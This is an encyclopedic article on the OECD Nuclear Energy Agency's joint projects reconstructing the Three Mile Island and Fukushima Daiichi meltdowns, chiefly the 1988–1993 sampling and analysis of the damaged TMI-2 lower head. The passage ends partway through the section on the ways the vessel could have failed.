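# Joint international analysis of the Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accidents

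## Two nuclear accidents and the agency that studied them jointly

The joint international analyses of the Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi accidents are a series of research projects that reconstruct what happened inside four nuclear reactors that melted down. One was at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and three were at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, in March 2011. The projects began in 1988 and operate under the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most of their members come from countries other than the United States and Japan. The projects have cut samples from a damaged reactor vessel, simulated the same meltdowns with competing computer programs and prepared laboratories to analyse melted fuel. They are also a precedent for governments that may want to jointly investigate a serious failure of another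 technology, such as artificial intelligence.

### How a reactor is cooled, and how it melts

A nuclear power station makes steam to turn a turbine. The heat comes from uranium atoms splitting in the core, which consists of thousands of thin metal tubes full of fuel pellets. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the water around the core liquid. In the steam generators, that water passes its heat to a separate circuit. The Fukushima reactors were boiling water reactors, in which the water boils around the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

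In both designs, the core and its water sit in the reactor vessel, which is made of thick steel and has a bowl-shaped bottom called the lower head. The vessel is surrounded by the containment, a sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material. At Fukushima, the containment includes the suppression chamber, a ring-shaped tank of water that condenses steam from the reactor. Each Fukushima vessel rests on a concrete pedestal. The space inside the pedestal is directly under the lower head, so fuel that melts through the vessel lands there first.

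Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, and at both sites they did. They have no effect on decay heat, which the radioactive products in the fuel go on giving off after the chain reaction has ended. A standard approximation for its size is

P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the reactor's full power, t the number of seconds since shutdown and T the number of seconds it had run before. For a reactor that has run for a year, the formula gives about 6 per cent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and 0.5 per cent after a day. These are small fractions of a very large number. Fukushima Unit 1, the smallest of the three that melted, produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after shutdown it still produced about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour.

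Operators therefore have to keep replacing the water or removing the heat for days. Otherwise the water level drops below the top of the fuel and the exposed tubes heat up. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy, and at around 1,200 °C zirconium reacts quickly with steam. The reaction gives off more heat and produces hydrogen, which can explode. Metal parts of the core melt, then the fuel, and the melt runs downwards. Engineers call this a severe accident. If the melt gets through the lower head, it can erode the concrete underneath. The melt eventually solidifies into fuel debris, a mixture of fuel, metal and sometimes concrete.

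The overheated fuel also releases fission products such as caesium-137 and iodine-131, which are radioactive elements that form when uranium splits. An accident's source term is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material it releases.

### Three Mile Island Unit 2, March 1979

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear regulator. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. The steam generators were no longer removing heat, so pressure rose in the circuit around the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. An instrument in the control room indicated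 that the valve had closed.

The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, since the vessel was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the same circuit, which was high. They feared the pressuriser would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water flowing into the system. The falling pressure also made the main coolant pumps vibrate, so they turned the pumps off. About 100 minutes into the accident, the water was dropping below the top of the core and damage began. At 224 minutes, molten material reached the lower head of the vessel.

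The vessel held, and very little radioactivity escaped. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with a natural background of 100 to 125 millirem a year. The state of the core took years to establish. Nobody entered the reactor building until July 1980, workers took the top off the vessel in July 1984, and they removed fuel from October 1985 to January 1990. According to the NEA's *Three Mile Island Reactor Pressure Vessel Investigation Project (TMI-VIP)*, it took eight to ten years to discover that the lower head might have failed.

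### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and the three reactors then operating shut down as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the cooling circuits and electrical power, according to NEA's *Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident*. Over the next three days all three cores overheated, at different times and after quite different sequences of events. The clock times below come from NEA's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant* (2016), whose chronology draws mainly on information from the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

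**Unit 1** had isolation condensers, which condense steam from the reactor in pipes running through a tank of water and return the water to the reactor. They ran four times before the tsunami, for about 17 minutes in total. The operators stopped the last run at 15:34, two minutes before the tsunami arrived. They opened valves on one condenser for seven minutes that evening and again at 21:30, but the benchmark report treats the system as having worked only before the tsunami. In an early NEA account, however, the condenser cooled the reactor after the power failed, until its water boiled off. No fresh water entered the reactor until about 04:00 on 12 March, more than twelve hours after the tsunami. The core must have begun to fail on the evening of 11 March. When operators entered the reactor building at 21:00, their dosimeters already showed 0.8 millisieverts. The building exploded at 15:36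 the next day.

**Unit 2** depended on its reactor core isolation cooling system (RCIC), a pump driven by a small turbine that runs on steam from the reactor. The pump needs no outside electricity to turn, but its controls do. The operators restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before the unit lost all power, and it ran for nearly three days with nobody able to control it. At 13:25 on 14 March the operators concluded from the falling water level that it had stopped. Fire engines can push water into a reactor only at low pressure, so the crew had to open a relief valve first, and the pressure began to drop at 18:00. Releasing steam also lowered the water level. In every team's first round of calculations, the water then fell below the top of the fuel, which began to heat up about 75 hours after the earthquake. Workers found at 19:20 that the fire engines had run out of fuel, and restarted them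 at 19:54 and 19:57.

**Unit 3** kept its batteries after the tsunami, so its operators could still control the steam-driven pumps. The RCIC ran from 16:03 on 11 March until it tripped at 11:36 the next morning. A larger steam-driven pump, the high pressure coolant injection system (HPCI), started automatically at 12:35 and ran until the operators stopped it by hand at 02:42 on 13 March. The core then went without cooling for nearly seven hours, until fire engines began injecting fresh water at 09:25. Core damage most likely began that morning, though it may have begun earlier if the HPCI had been delivering too little water. The reactor building exploded at 11:01 on 14 March.

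These times are more certain than any conclusions about the fuel drawn from them. They record when a pump or a fire engine was running, but give little indication of how much water reached the core. Nobody measured that amount, which strongly affects how much fuel melted and where it went. The benchmark report, completed in March 2015, noted that there was still no direct evidence of melting in any of the three reactors.

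### Inquiries into responsibility

Both countries set up inquiries long before anyone could examine the fuel. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident and its possible consequences for the health and safety of the public and the plant's workers. The commission reported in October 1979, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade body. That was nine months before the first person entered the reactor building. The commission's staff investigated the conduct of the utility, its suppliers and the NRC itself.

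Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, and the government set up a committee under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studies failures. Both delivered their final reports in July 2012. Kurokawa's commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The first international reconstruction of the meltdowns began that November.

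An inquiry of this kind can use witnesses and documents to establish whether a regulator was too close to a utility, or whether operators had proper training, without knowing where the fuel ended up. The NEA's projects took on the physical questions, such as how hot the steel got, when the vessel failed and where the fuel is now. None of the four objectives of the first Fukushima benchmark concerns fault. The two kinds of work overlap slightly, since a simulation of Unit 3 has to include the time when somebody switched off the HPCI, though the reason for doing so matters only to an inquiry.

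### The Nuclear Energy Agency and its joint projects

The NEA, founded in 1958, is a semi-autonomous body within the OECD, with its offices just outside Paris. It helps its members co-operate on the science, technology and law of nuclear power, but has no authority to license or inspect reactors. Ivanova and Mathers (2023), in *NEA nuclear science and education initiatives*, count 34 member countries, which operate about 80 per cent of the world's nuclear capacity. In 2018 the NEA had a small staff of 115, eight standing committees and 24 joint projects funded by their participants.

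The most relevant committee here is the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), which dates from 1973 and brings together senior scientists, engineers and regulators. According to the NEA (2024), its tasks include reviewing the state of knowledge, starting research where results disagree and helping to establish joint projects.

A joint project is legally and financially separate from the committees' ordinary work. Countries choose whether to join, and those that do share the cost. Nearly 60 such projects in nuclear safety have been completed, according to the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*. Proposals can come from different sources. The NRC asked for the Three Mile Island vessel project once it was clear that molten fuel had reached the lower head. Japan proposed the first Fukushima benchmark to the CSNI, which agreed to it in 2012.

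The members then sign an agreement that sets out who takes part, who does the work and who pays. NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* is an example from outside the accident projects. Under it, parties with a special interest in a set of experiments propose them jointly and undertake to provide money, contributions in kind or both. The organisation that runs the experiments must belong to that group.

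Three bodies run a typical project, and a meeting agenda from FACE, the most recent of the general Fukushima projects, shows fairly well how they divide the work. *Convocation of the Second Meeting of the Programme Review Group* (Kumagai, 2023) allotted most of three days in Tokyo to the technical body, the Programme Review Group, where specialists presented calculations, inspection results and plans for laboratory work. The Management Board, which represents the members, met briefly before and after. It had to approve changes to the agreement and the entry of two Czech organisations, each unanimously, and then review and endorse the technical group's decisions. The third body, the operating agent, carries out or coordinates the project and spends its money. In FACE this is the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a state research institute. The NEA supplies the secretariat.

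Members typically keep the results to themselves for three years after a project ends. The NEA's Data Bank then provides them on request to people who work for organisations in its member countries, but they are still not openly published.

### Severe accident codes and benchmarks

No instrument followed the fuel as it melted, so most of what the projects concluded about Fukushima rests on severe accident codes. These are computer programs that simulate a core melting, the vessel failing and radioactive material escaping. Several countries developed them after Three Mile Island, among them MELCOR and MAAP in the United States and ASTEC in France. A run goes roughly like this:

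1. The analyst describes the plant as a set of connected compartments and divides the core into rings and layers. In the first Fukushima benchmark the coarsest core model had 24 cells and the finest 156.
2. The analyst supplies the boundary conditions, the facts that the code is given and does not calculate. The times and amounts of water injection are the most important.
3. For each short step of time, the code balances mass and energy in every compartment and works out pressure, water level and temperature.
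4. As the fuel dries out and heats up, the code calculates the reaction between zirconium and steam, and the hydrogen and extra heat that come from it.
5. When materials pass their melting points, the code moves them down through the core and into the lower head, where they may meet water.
6. It tests whether the vessel fails, and if so lets the melt out onto the concrete and calculates how far it eats in.
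7. Throughout, it tracks pressure and leaks in the containment and, where the study calls for it, the path of the fission products.

Some of these steps are modeled with detailed physics. For others, the analyst sets a parameter, such as the temperature at which a fuel rod collapses, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. The early steps are more reliable. Once the core has lost its shape, the codes differ in how they model the movement of the debris, how much of its surface touches water and how the lower head fails, and each difference affects the next step.

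A benchmark tests how much such choices matter. Several teams solve the same problem and compare their answers with each other and with measurements. If two teams run the same code and disagree, the cause must be the version or how they set it up. When different codes disagree despite starting from the same inputs, the difference may come from how they model the physics. Agreement is harder to interpret because programs that share equations can share mistakes, and five of the thirteen entries in the first Fukushima benchmark used some version of MELCOR. Comparison with measurements is therefore stronger evidence, but there were few measurements at Fukushima.

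### The eight projects

The vessel project, which examined actual steel, cost 9 million dollars, while none of the seven Fukushima projects had a budget as large as a million euros. The first two Fukushima projects were phases of the Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station (BSAF). The end date of phase 1 is slightly uncertain. NEA's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* lists a project period ending in March 2014 but also gives 2015 as the year the phase closed, and the teams held their final meeting in November 2014.

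Three projects then overlapped. TCOFF dealt with the chemistry of melted fuel and had a different parent committee, the NEA's Nuclear Science Committee (NEA, *Thermodynamic characterisation of severe accident analyses*). The other two were PreADES and ARC-F, whose members together planned FACE as the successor to both (NEA, *Preparatory Study on Analysis of Fuel Debris (PreADES) Project*; NEA, *Analysis of Information from Reactor Building and Containment Vessel and Water Sampling*). NEA's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Accident Information Collection and Evaluation (FACE) Project* gives the dates and members of FACE, and NEA's *Thermodynamic characterisation of fuel debris and fission products* gives those of both TCOFF phases. TCOFF-2 has since widened its scope to other reactors and new types of fuel (NEA, *TCOFF-2 project members meet in Tokyo to review progress*, 2026).

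| Project | Period | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Vessel Investigation Project (TMI-VIP) | January 1988 – March 1993 | 11 countries | Examine steel from the lower head and estimate how close the vessel came to failing |
| BSAF phase 1 | November 2012 – 2015 | 8 countries | Simulate the first six days in Units 1 to 3 |
| BSAF phase 2 | April 2015 – March 2018 | 11 countries | Extend the simulations to three weeks and to the release of fission products |
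| TCOFF (Thermodynamic Characterisation of Fuel Debris and Fission Products) | June 2017 – July 2020 | 10 countries and the European Commission | Study how fuel, metal, concrete and fission products react in a meltdown |
| PreADES (Preparatory Study on Analysis of Fuel Debris) | December 2017 – December 2021 | 7 countries and the European Commission | Prepare for the retrieval and analysis of fuel debris |
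| ARC-F (Analysis of Information from Reactor Buildings and Containment Vessels) | January 2019 – December 2021 | 12 countries | Refine the accident scenarios and collect public data from the site |
| FACE (Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Accident Information Collection and Evaluation) | July 2022 – July 2026 | 12 countries and the European Commission | Interpret new inspections, analyse uranium-bearing particles and compare laboratories |
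| TCOFF-2 | August 2022 – February 2027 | 6 countries and the European Commission | Improve the data and models for reactions between melted materials |

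## Cutting samples from the Three Mile Island reactor vessel, 1988–1993

### The changing picture of the core

In 1979, engineers believed that the accident at Three Mile Island had damaged mostly the cladding, the thin metal tubes around the fuel pellets. By the mid-1980s they had found a void where the top of the core had been. By 1987 they knew that at least 45 per cent of the core, about 62 tonnes, had melted, and that about 19 tonnes of debris lay on the lower head.

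The lower head was hard to inspect because the remains of the core and its steel supports stood above it. Akers, Jensen and Schuetz (1994) report in *Examination of Relocated Fuel Debris Adjacent to the Lower Head* that crews filmed the space over it in 1985 and again in 1986, while drilling samples out of the core. All three worked at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, a government laboratory that examined much of the material from the accident. By their account, the melt poured onto the lower head for about two minutes, so on average more than 150 kilograms arrived every second.

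The US Department of Energy set up the first research programme on the damaged core. Its sponsors were the NRC, the plant's owner General Public Utilities Nuclear, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the American electricity industry. The programme covered how the damage had spread, what had happened to the fuel and the surrounding metal, and how the fission products had behaved. Before drilling began, crews took pieces from the surface of the debris on the lower head, while it was still free of material from higher up.

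The first results from these pieces appeared in 1986 in *TMI-2 lower vessel debris examinations*, a conference paper from the Idaho laboratory's operator and Argonne National Laboratory. Some areas of the debris were almost pure fuel, which meant that they had reached temperatures of up to 3,100 kelvin (about 2,830 °C), close to the melting point of uranium dioxide. The debris still held up to 22 per cent of the caesium-137 that a computer program predicted for the fuel. That was a lot for an element that boils below 700 °C, and it directly affected the source term, since caesium that stays in the debris cannot escape from the plant.

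Part of the department's programme later became an international collaboration under the NEA, but it was still mainly a study of the core. Material far hotter than steel's melting point of roughly 1,500 °C had poured onto the lower head, yet the lower head had held, and researchers could not explain this by examining more debris. To find out how hot the steel had become, they would have to cut samples from it.

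### A second project, for the vessel

The NRC proposed such a project to the NEA in October 1987. According to the NEA, the Department of Energy had planned its programme before anyone realised how far the accident had progressed. Heat had also damaged instrument structures near the lower head. This damage mattered because the instruments enter the core from below through nozzles in the steel, and the vessel might have failed at any of these openings even if the steel around it had stayed intact.

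Eleven countries signed the agreement in June 1988, although the official project period starts that January. They wanted to know how the vessel could have failed and how much margin it had left. To find out, they needed evidence of how hot the steel had become, how heat and chemical attack had damaged it, and how strong it was when hot. They could then calculate how close the vessel had come to failing.

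The eleven countries had twelve sponsoring organisations because the United States had two, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute. Finland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland took part through their safety authorities or energy offices, and most of the others through nuclear research bodies. Neither the plant's owner nor the Department of Energy was a sponsor, although the department's laboratories in Idaho and at Argonne did much of the work.

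MPR Associates, an engineering company, recovered the steel samples. Argonne inspected and decontaminated them, then cut them into small specimens. Idaho then estimated the temperatures the steel had reached by examining specimens under a microscope, and laboratories in seven European countries examined further specimens. Argonne and its European partners planned the strength tests together, but first they asked the Idaho analysts who would do the failure calculations which temperatures and properties they needed. As a result, few tests produced data the analysts did not need.

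### Thirty days to take the samples

Crews had to remove the debris before they could reach the steel. They probed the lower head on 15 February 1989 and later removed the loose rubble. Under it they found a hard layer, less than 5 centimetres thick in some places and up to 45 centimetres in others. They broke this layer by dropping a 136-kilogram hammer on it from about 6 metres, and kept some of the pieces for analysis.

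The project then had 30 days to sample the steel itself. The crew worked with long tools from a platform 40 feet (12 metres) above the lower head, whose surface was still radioactive. They got no samples in the first half of that period, but by the end, in February 1990, they had 15 pieces of steel, 14 nozzles and 2 guide tubes. Guide tubes are the sleeves that lead instruments from the nozzles towards the core. The sampling cost about half of the project's 9 million dollars.

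Each steel sample was a prism about 15 to 18 centimetres long, 6 to 9 wide and 6 to 8 deep. The tool wore through the metal along two sloping planes that met below the surface, so each sample came out as a wedge. The cuts went through only about half the thickness of the lower head, so the samples include the inner surface, which was hottest, but nothing from the outer half of the wall.

*Results of Mechanical Tests and Supplementary Microstructural Examinations* (Diercks and Neimark, 1994) describes how the project chose where to cut. Some samples came from near the point where the main stream of melt had landed, some from under the thickest debris, and some from a quadrant where the debris had set in a wall like the front of a lava flow. One came from a spot the melt had never touched, to serve as a control. Others came from around the nozzles, especially where cameras had found cracks.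 At one position, G-6, the crew saw cracks but took no sample. This was a sensible use of 15 samples, but it left large areas of the lower head unsampled.

A U-shaped crack around one of the nozzles went about 3 millimetres into the vessel steel. The staff on site who first looked at the sample from there, E-6, thought that the crack went all the way through the sample, more than 6 centimetres into the wall. Examination at Argonne showed that they had mistaken the line where the two cutting planes met for the crack.

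### How to read a temperature from steel

No instrument had measured the temperature of the lower head during the accident, so the laboratories had to work it out from the lasting changes that heat had made in the structure of the steel.

The lower head consists of a strong low-alloy steel with a thin layer of stainless steel welded onto the inside to resist corrosion. Near the boundary between the two metals, the manufacturer's welding left a heat-altered band about 8 millimetres deep in the vessel steel and a thin, feathery layer of carbides, which are compounds of carbon and metal. Both marks should still be visible in any part of the lower head that stayed fairly cool in 1979.

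At 727 °C this steel begins to change its crystal structure and turn into austenite, a form that is stable only when hot. On cooling it changes back, but into new crystals, or grains, and the old welding band disappears. Further changes follow as the temperature rises:

| Temperature reached | What a microscope shows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Above 727 °C | The steel has partly changed its structure, and the welding band begins to disappear |
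| About 830 °C | The change is complete |
| About 900 °C | The carbide layer starts to dissolve after some 10 minutes, and the grains start to grow |
| Above 1,000 °C | The grains are much larger |
| 1,000–1,100 °C | Small islands of ferrite, another form of iron, become rounded in the stainless steel layer |

To estimate how hot the samples had been, the laboratories needed similar steel with a known heating history. They heated pieces from the lower head of the Midland reactor, which never went into use, to a chosen temperature for a chosen time, cooled them, and compared them under the microscope with the samples from the accident. Idaho did the same with pieces of the Three Mile Island steel itself. If the grains in a sample matched those in a reference piece that had spent two hours at 1,000 to 1,100 °C, for example, the sample had probably been about that hot.

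Grain size depends on time as well as temperature, however. Half an hour at one temperature can produce much the same grains as two hours at a slightly lower one. Idaho's estimate of 1,075 to 1,100 °C for sample E-8 assumes that the steel spent 30 minutes at its peak temperature, so the range would change if the true time was very different.

The laboratories used hardness to estimate how fast the steel had cooled, because steel of this type is harder when it cools quickly from above the transformation temperature. They pressed a small diamond into the metal at regular distances from the surface and measured the dents. Near the inner surface of E-6 the hardness was 250 to 260 on the Vickers scale, which Argonne took to mean cooling at 10 to 100 °C a minute. A hardness profile also helps show how deep the heating went, because the values drop where the steel never reached 727 °C.

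Almost none of these methods work below 727 °C. The steel keeps its old structure, so a part that reached 700 °C looks much like one that never rose above its normal working temperature. The temperatures over most of the lower head are therefore known only to lie between 327 °C, roughly the plant's normal temperature, and 727 °C. The one faint clue to a narrower range came from the British laboratory, which found that the steel in four of the cooler samples had softened slightly in a way that suggested temperatures not far below 727 °C, at least near the surface.

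### The hot spot

Four samples, E-6, E-8, F-10 and G-8, had been far hotter than the rest. They came from an oval area near the bottom of the lower head, about 1 metre by 0.8 metres. *Reactor vessel lower head integrity*, a later conference paper, also gives the area a diameter of about 1 metre. The inner surface of this area reached about 1,100 °C and stayed near that temperature for up to 30 minutes. It then cooled at between 10 and 100 °C a minute.

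The heat reached deep into the vessel wall. From E-8, Finland's laboratory estimated temperatures of 1,100 °C in the stainless steel layer, 1,050 °C at 2 millimetres below it, 1,000 °C at 21 millimetres and 950 °C at 34 millimetres. Idaho estimated that the steel 45 millimetres down had been only 50 to 150 °C cooler than the surface. At least a third of the wall's thickness in this area had been close to 1,000 °C, whereas heating confined to a thin surface layer would have posed little threat to the vessel.

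The hot spot had a sharp edge. Sample H-8 lay right next to G-8. Both American laboratories first examined the far end of H-8 and found that it had stayed below 727 °C. Idaho then wanted a specimen from the near end, but could not clean it well enough for its microscope laboratory, which could handle only material free of radioactivity. Instead, it used strips of metal left over from making the strength specimens. Three of the six strips had been above 727 °C, but only in the last 15 to 25 millimetres next to the hot spot. The other three showed no change, even though they came from the side that should have been slightly closer to the heat.

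The depth of the debris does not seem to explain where the hot spot was. Akers and colleagues report that the hard layer was thickest around positions H-9 and H-10, but nearby H-8 had been very hot only at one end.

### Which country tested what

Diercks and Neimark collected the results from all the laboratories. The 15 samples yielded 89 specimens for the microscope, 171 for pulling and stretching tests, and 33 for impact tests. Of the microscope specimens, 32 went to Europe. Germany and Britain received nine each, Belgium, France, Italy and Spain three each, and Finland two. Belgium, France and Spain also did strength tests, and Italy did the impact tests. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland belonged to the project but received none of this steel.

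For eight of the samples, every laboratory that examined the steel concluded that it had stayed below 727 °C. The table gives the temperatures for the other seven in °C.

| Sample | European laboratories | Argonne | Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-6 | – | 1,000–1,100 | 1,075–1,100 |
| E-8 | Finland 1,100 at the surface; France 1,000–1,100; Spain above 1,000; Germany above 850, probably above 1,000; Belgium above 727 | 1,000–1,100 | 1,075–1,100 |
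| G-8 | – | 1,000–1,100 | 1,040–1,060 |
| F-10 | Britain above 727 | 900–1,000 | 1,040–1,060 |
| H-8 | – | below 727 | above 727 at one end |
| F-5 | Germany 730–850 to a depth of 15 mm; Britain above 727 to 15 mm; Belgium above 727 to 20–30 mm, with doubts | below 727 | below 727 |
| M-11 | Britain 727 or slightly more in the first few mm; France, Germany and Spain below 727 | below 727 | below 727 |

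Sample E-8 is the best test of the method, because seven laboratories in six countries examined it and their results did not conflict. The Belgian figure looks low only because it is a lower limit. The Belgian laboratory saw the same signs as the others, including the loss of the welding band, grain growth and rounded ferrite. The French laboratory also ran heating experiments in which it cooled the steel at 1 °C a minute, and concluded that the real cooling had been much faster, probably 50 to 100 °C a minute. That fits the American estimates, although one sentence by Diercks and Neimark gives the rate for E-8 per second instead of per minute, evidently by mistake.

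The laboratories' agreement makes careless work by one of them an unlikely explanation for the hot spot. However, they were all looking for the same few changes, so an error in the method is still possible.

F-5, which came from close to the hot spot, caused the most serious disagreement. Argonne and Idaho found that it had stayed below 727 °C, since the old welding band was still there. Three European laboratories then reported that it had exceeded 727 °C. All three had measured hardnesses of about 230 to 250 down to a depth of 15 to 30 millimetres, whereas Idaho had found about 210 in only the first 5 millimetres. Idaho suspected that the temperature had varied across its specimen, so it measured the back, which also indicated a temperature below 727 °C.

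The Belgians were unsure of their own result. Their report, *Examination Report of the Samples of the TMI-2 RPV* (1992), covers samples from three places on the lower head, including F-5. They too could still see the welding band in F-5, which should have vanished if the steel had fully transformed. They suggested that the hard zone might predate the accident and have formed when the steel was locally overheated during manufacture, before the stainless layer was added. Diercks and Neimark preferred the explanation that each laboratory was right about its own specimens and that the temperature varied over a short distance, as one would expect at the edge of a hot spot.

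That explanation is plausible, and the leftover strips from H-8 support it. But the project could not properly test it because each laboratory had a different piece of F-5, so nobody could tell variation in the steel from differences between laboratories. Exchanging the same specimens would have distinguished the two. The project had used this kind of round-robin earlier, when several laboratories did stretching tests on the Midland steel.

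Sample M-11 lay about 1.5 metres from the centre of the hot spot. Five laboratories found nothing unusual in it, but the British found subtle signs that the few millimetres of steel just below the stainless layer had reached 727 °C. If they were right, parts of the lower head well away from the hot spot came close to the top of the 327 to 727 °C range.

The two American laboratories disagreed about the temperature of sample F-10. Argonne's range ends at 1,000 °C, and Idaho's begins at 1,040 °C. Argonne based its lower estimate mainly on the sample's grains, which were smaller than those in E-6 and E-8. The laboratories agreed that F-10 was part of the hot spot.

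### How strong the steel was

The laboratories tested the steel's strength by pulling small flat bars until they broke. At room temperature, steel that had stayed relatively cool in the accident had a tensile strength of 594 megapascals in the Belgian tests, 581 in the French, 600 in the Spanish and 592 at Argonne, a spread of about 3 per cent. At 600 °C the four results ranged from 239 to 257 megapascals. At 700 °C the spread was much wider, from 110 in Spain to 146 in France, though the bars came from different samples.

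The steel loses strength very quickly as it heats up. It has less than half of its normal strength at 600 °C and less than a tenth at 900 °C. The laboratories could not tell from microscopy where between 327 °C and 700 °C the temperature of most of the lower head had been. This gap matters because the steel still has most of its strength at 327 °C but only about a fifth or a quarter at 700 °C.

Hot steel can also fail slowly, by creep, under a load that it could carry for a short time. The laboratories loaded specimens at 600 to 1,200 °C until they broke, using loads intended to break them in about 1 to 100 hours. At 600 °C the steel from the accident behaved like the steel from Midland. At higher temperatures it resisted creep better than the Midland steel, and the difference grew with temperature. An analyst who had only the Midland results would have underestimated the strength of the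 Three Mile Island vessel.

The project did not have enough steel from the hot spot, so before some tests the laboratories heated specimens that had stayed cooler in the accident to around 1,000 °C for two hours. They had also sorted the samples by damage before the temperature work was complete, and some turned out to be in the wrong group. Spain ran one tensile test at 1,070 °C instead of 1,100 °C because of difficulties with the experiment, and France ran one at 1,150 °C instead of 1,200 °C. The laboratories found that earlier heating made no difference to creep, but none of the specimens they used to check this had gone much above 727 °C in the accident, so the finding does not cover the hot spot.

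The accident had left the hot spot harder and more brittle. At room temperature its steel was about 30 per cent stronger than the rest, at roughly 770 megapascals, because it had cooled so fast. In the Italian impact tests, a pendulum struck notched bars at different temperatures. Bars from F-10 absorbed up to about 120 joules and changed from brittle to tough behaviour at around 70 °C, compared with about 170 joules and 20 °C for bars from three samples that had stayed cooler in the accident. These figures describe the steel after the accident and are a poor guide to its strength while it was hot.

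### Nozzles, cracks and control-rod metal

The nozzles stood up from the lower head into the debris, and the melt had destroyed the upper parts of several. They were made of a nickel alloy that melts at about 1,400 °C, so the material around them must have been hundreds of degrees hotter than the steel surface ever became. Argonne and Idaho each examined some of the nozzles and wrote separate reports, which the NEA's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* lists among the project's results.

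The project found cracks in the stainless steel layer of three samples, all from the hot spot. In E-6 and G-8 the metal had torn while it was hot and soft, apparently because it shrank unevenly as it cooled. The deepest crack, in G-8, went about 6 millimetres into the vessel steel. The cracks in F-10 were small and may date from the vessel's manufacture.

Argonne used an electron microscope that can also identify chemical elements to examine the material that had run into the cracks. The walls of the crack in E-6 had a coating of iron, chromium and nickel oxides, which contained rounded beads of silver and cadmium and needles of indium and tin. Silver, indium and cadmium are the metals in the reactor's control rods. The coating had been liquid when the crack opened or soon afterwards. Most of the fuel fragments sat on top of it, which suggests that they arrived later.

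Diercks and Neimark inferred that material from the control rods was on the lower head before the main flow of fuel came down. This order is physically plausible because the control-rod alloy melts at about 800 °C, some 2,000 degrees below the fuel. The metal may also have helped cause the cracks. Argonne found that liquid silver and cadmium had seeped between the grains of the stainless steel, which would have weakened it. In G-8, there were also solid lumps of control-rod metal about 4 millimetres below the surface.

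The evidence for the sequence is good but not conclusive. A few flecks of fuel had solidified at the bottom of a crack, so some fuel must have been in the liquid when the cracks formed. Argonne also scraped loose particles from the surfaces of four samples but could not tell whether the particles had arrived before the main flow or with it. Some of the iron in the scrapings consisted of tiny spheres left by the cutting tool.

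### The debris next to the steel

Akers and colleagues analysed the hard debris that had lain on the lower head. They had between 1.2 and 2.7 kilograms from each of three quadrants. The north-west quadrant had almost no hard debris once the loose material was gone, and they did not trust the half-gram sample they got from it. The hammer had also mixed the layers. A piece might have come from anywhere within 15 to 30 centimetres of the steel, so the samples cannot show exactly what was touching the steel.

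The debris was much the same in all three quadrants. It was about 70 per cent uranium by weight, 14 per cent zirconium and 13 per cent oxygen. The remaining 3 per cent came from steel and nickel alloys. The crew saw no separate layer of metal. All the zirconium had combined with oxygen, so there must have been plenty of steam. The loose debris above was more porous and contained more iron and chromium.

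At some point the material had been hotter than 2,600 °C, although it had probably cooled somewhat by the time it landed, as a liquid or a slurry. Most of the caesium, iodine and noble gases had boiled off. The remaining fission products gave off about 0.13 watts per gram when the melt arrived and 0.096 watts per gram some six hours later, ten hours after shutdown. For 19 tonnes, that comes to about 2.5 megawatts at first and 1.8 megawatts at the later time. This heat could have kept the debris molten for a long time.

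The debris had also cooled slowly. Around the pores, it had separated into two oxides, one rich in uranium and the other in zirconium, which happens only during slow cooling, so water had not simply quenched the whole mass. Yet the steel under the hot spot had cooled by 10 to 100 °C a minute while the debris on top of it was still giving off heat. Any calculation of how the vessel survived had to account for both the slow cooling of the debris and the rapid cooling of the steel.

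## Calculating how close the Three Mile Island vessel came to failing

The project's central task was to calculate how near the lower head had come to failing, using data from the steel and debris samples. *Calculations to Estimate the Margin to Failure in the TMI-2 Vessel* (Stickler, Rempe and colleagues, 1994) gives the full analysis by the Idaho laboratory and the University of Wisconsin. Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the analysts used fairly simple models that they could run many times over a range of values.

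Their basic measure was the margin to failure:

margin = 1 − (stress in the metal ÷ strength of the metal at that temperature)

At a margin of 60 per cent, the metal carries 40 per cent of the load that would break it immediately. This measure does not account for creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load, which can tear a part hours later even if its margin is large. The analysts therefore also estimated how long each part would last before failing by creep.

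### Four ways to fail

Fifty-two instrument tubes enter the vessel through the lower head. Melt could have run down inside one of them to a point outside the vessel, where the hot tube might have burst (tube rupture). Heat could also have weakened the weld that held a tube in place, so that the pressure pushed the tube out (tube ejection). The steel of the lower head itself could have failed by creep, either at the hot spot (local failure) or over a much larger area (global failure).

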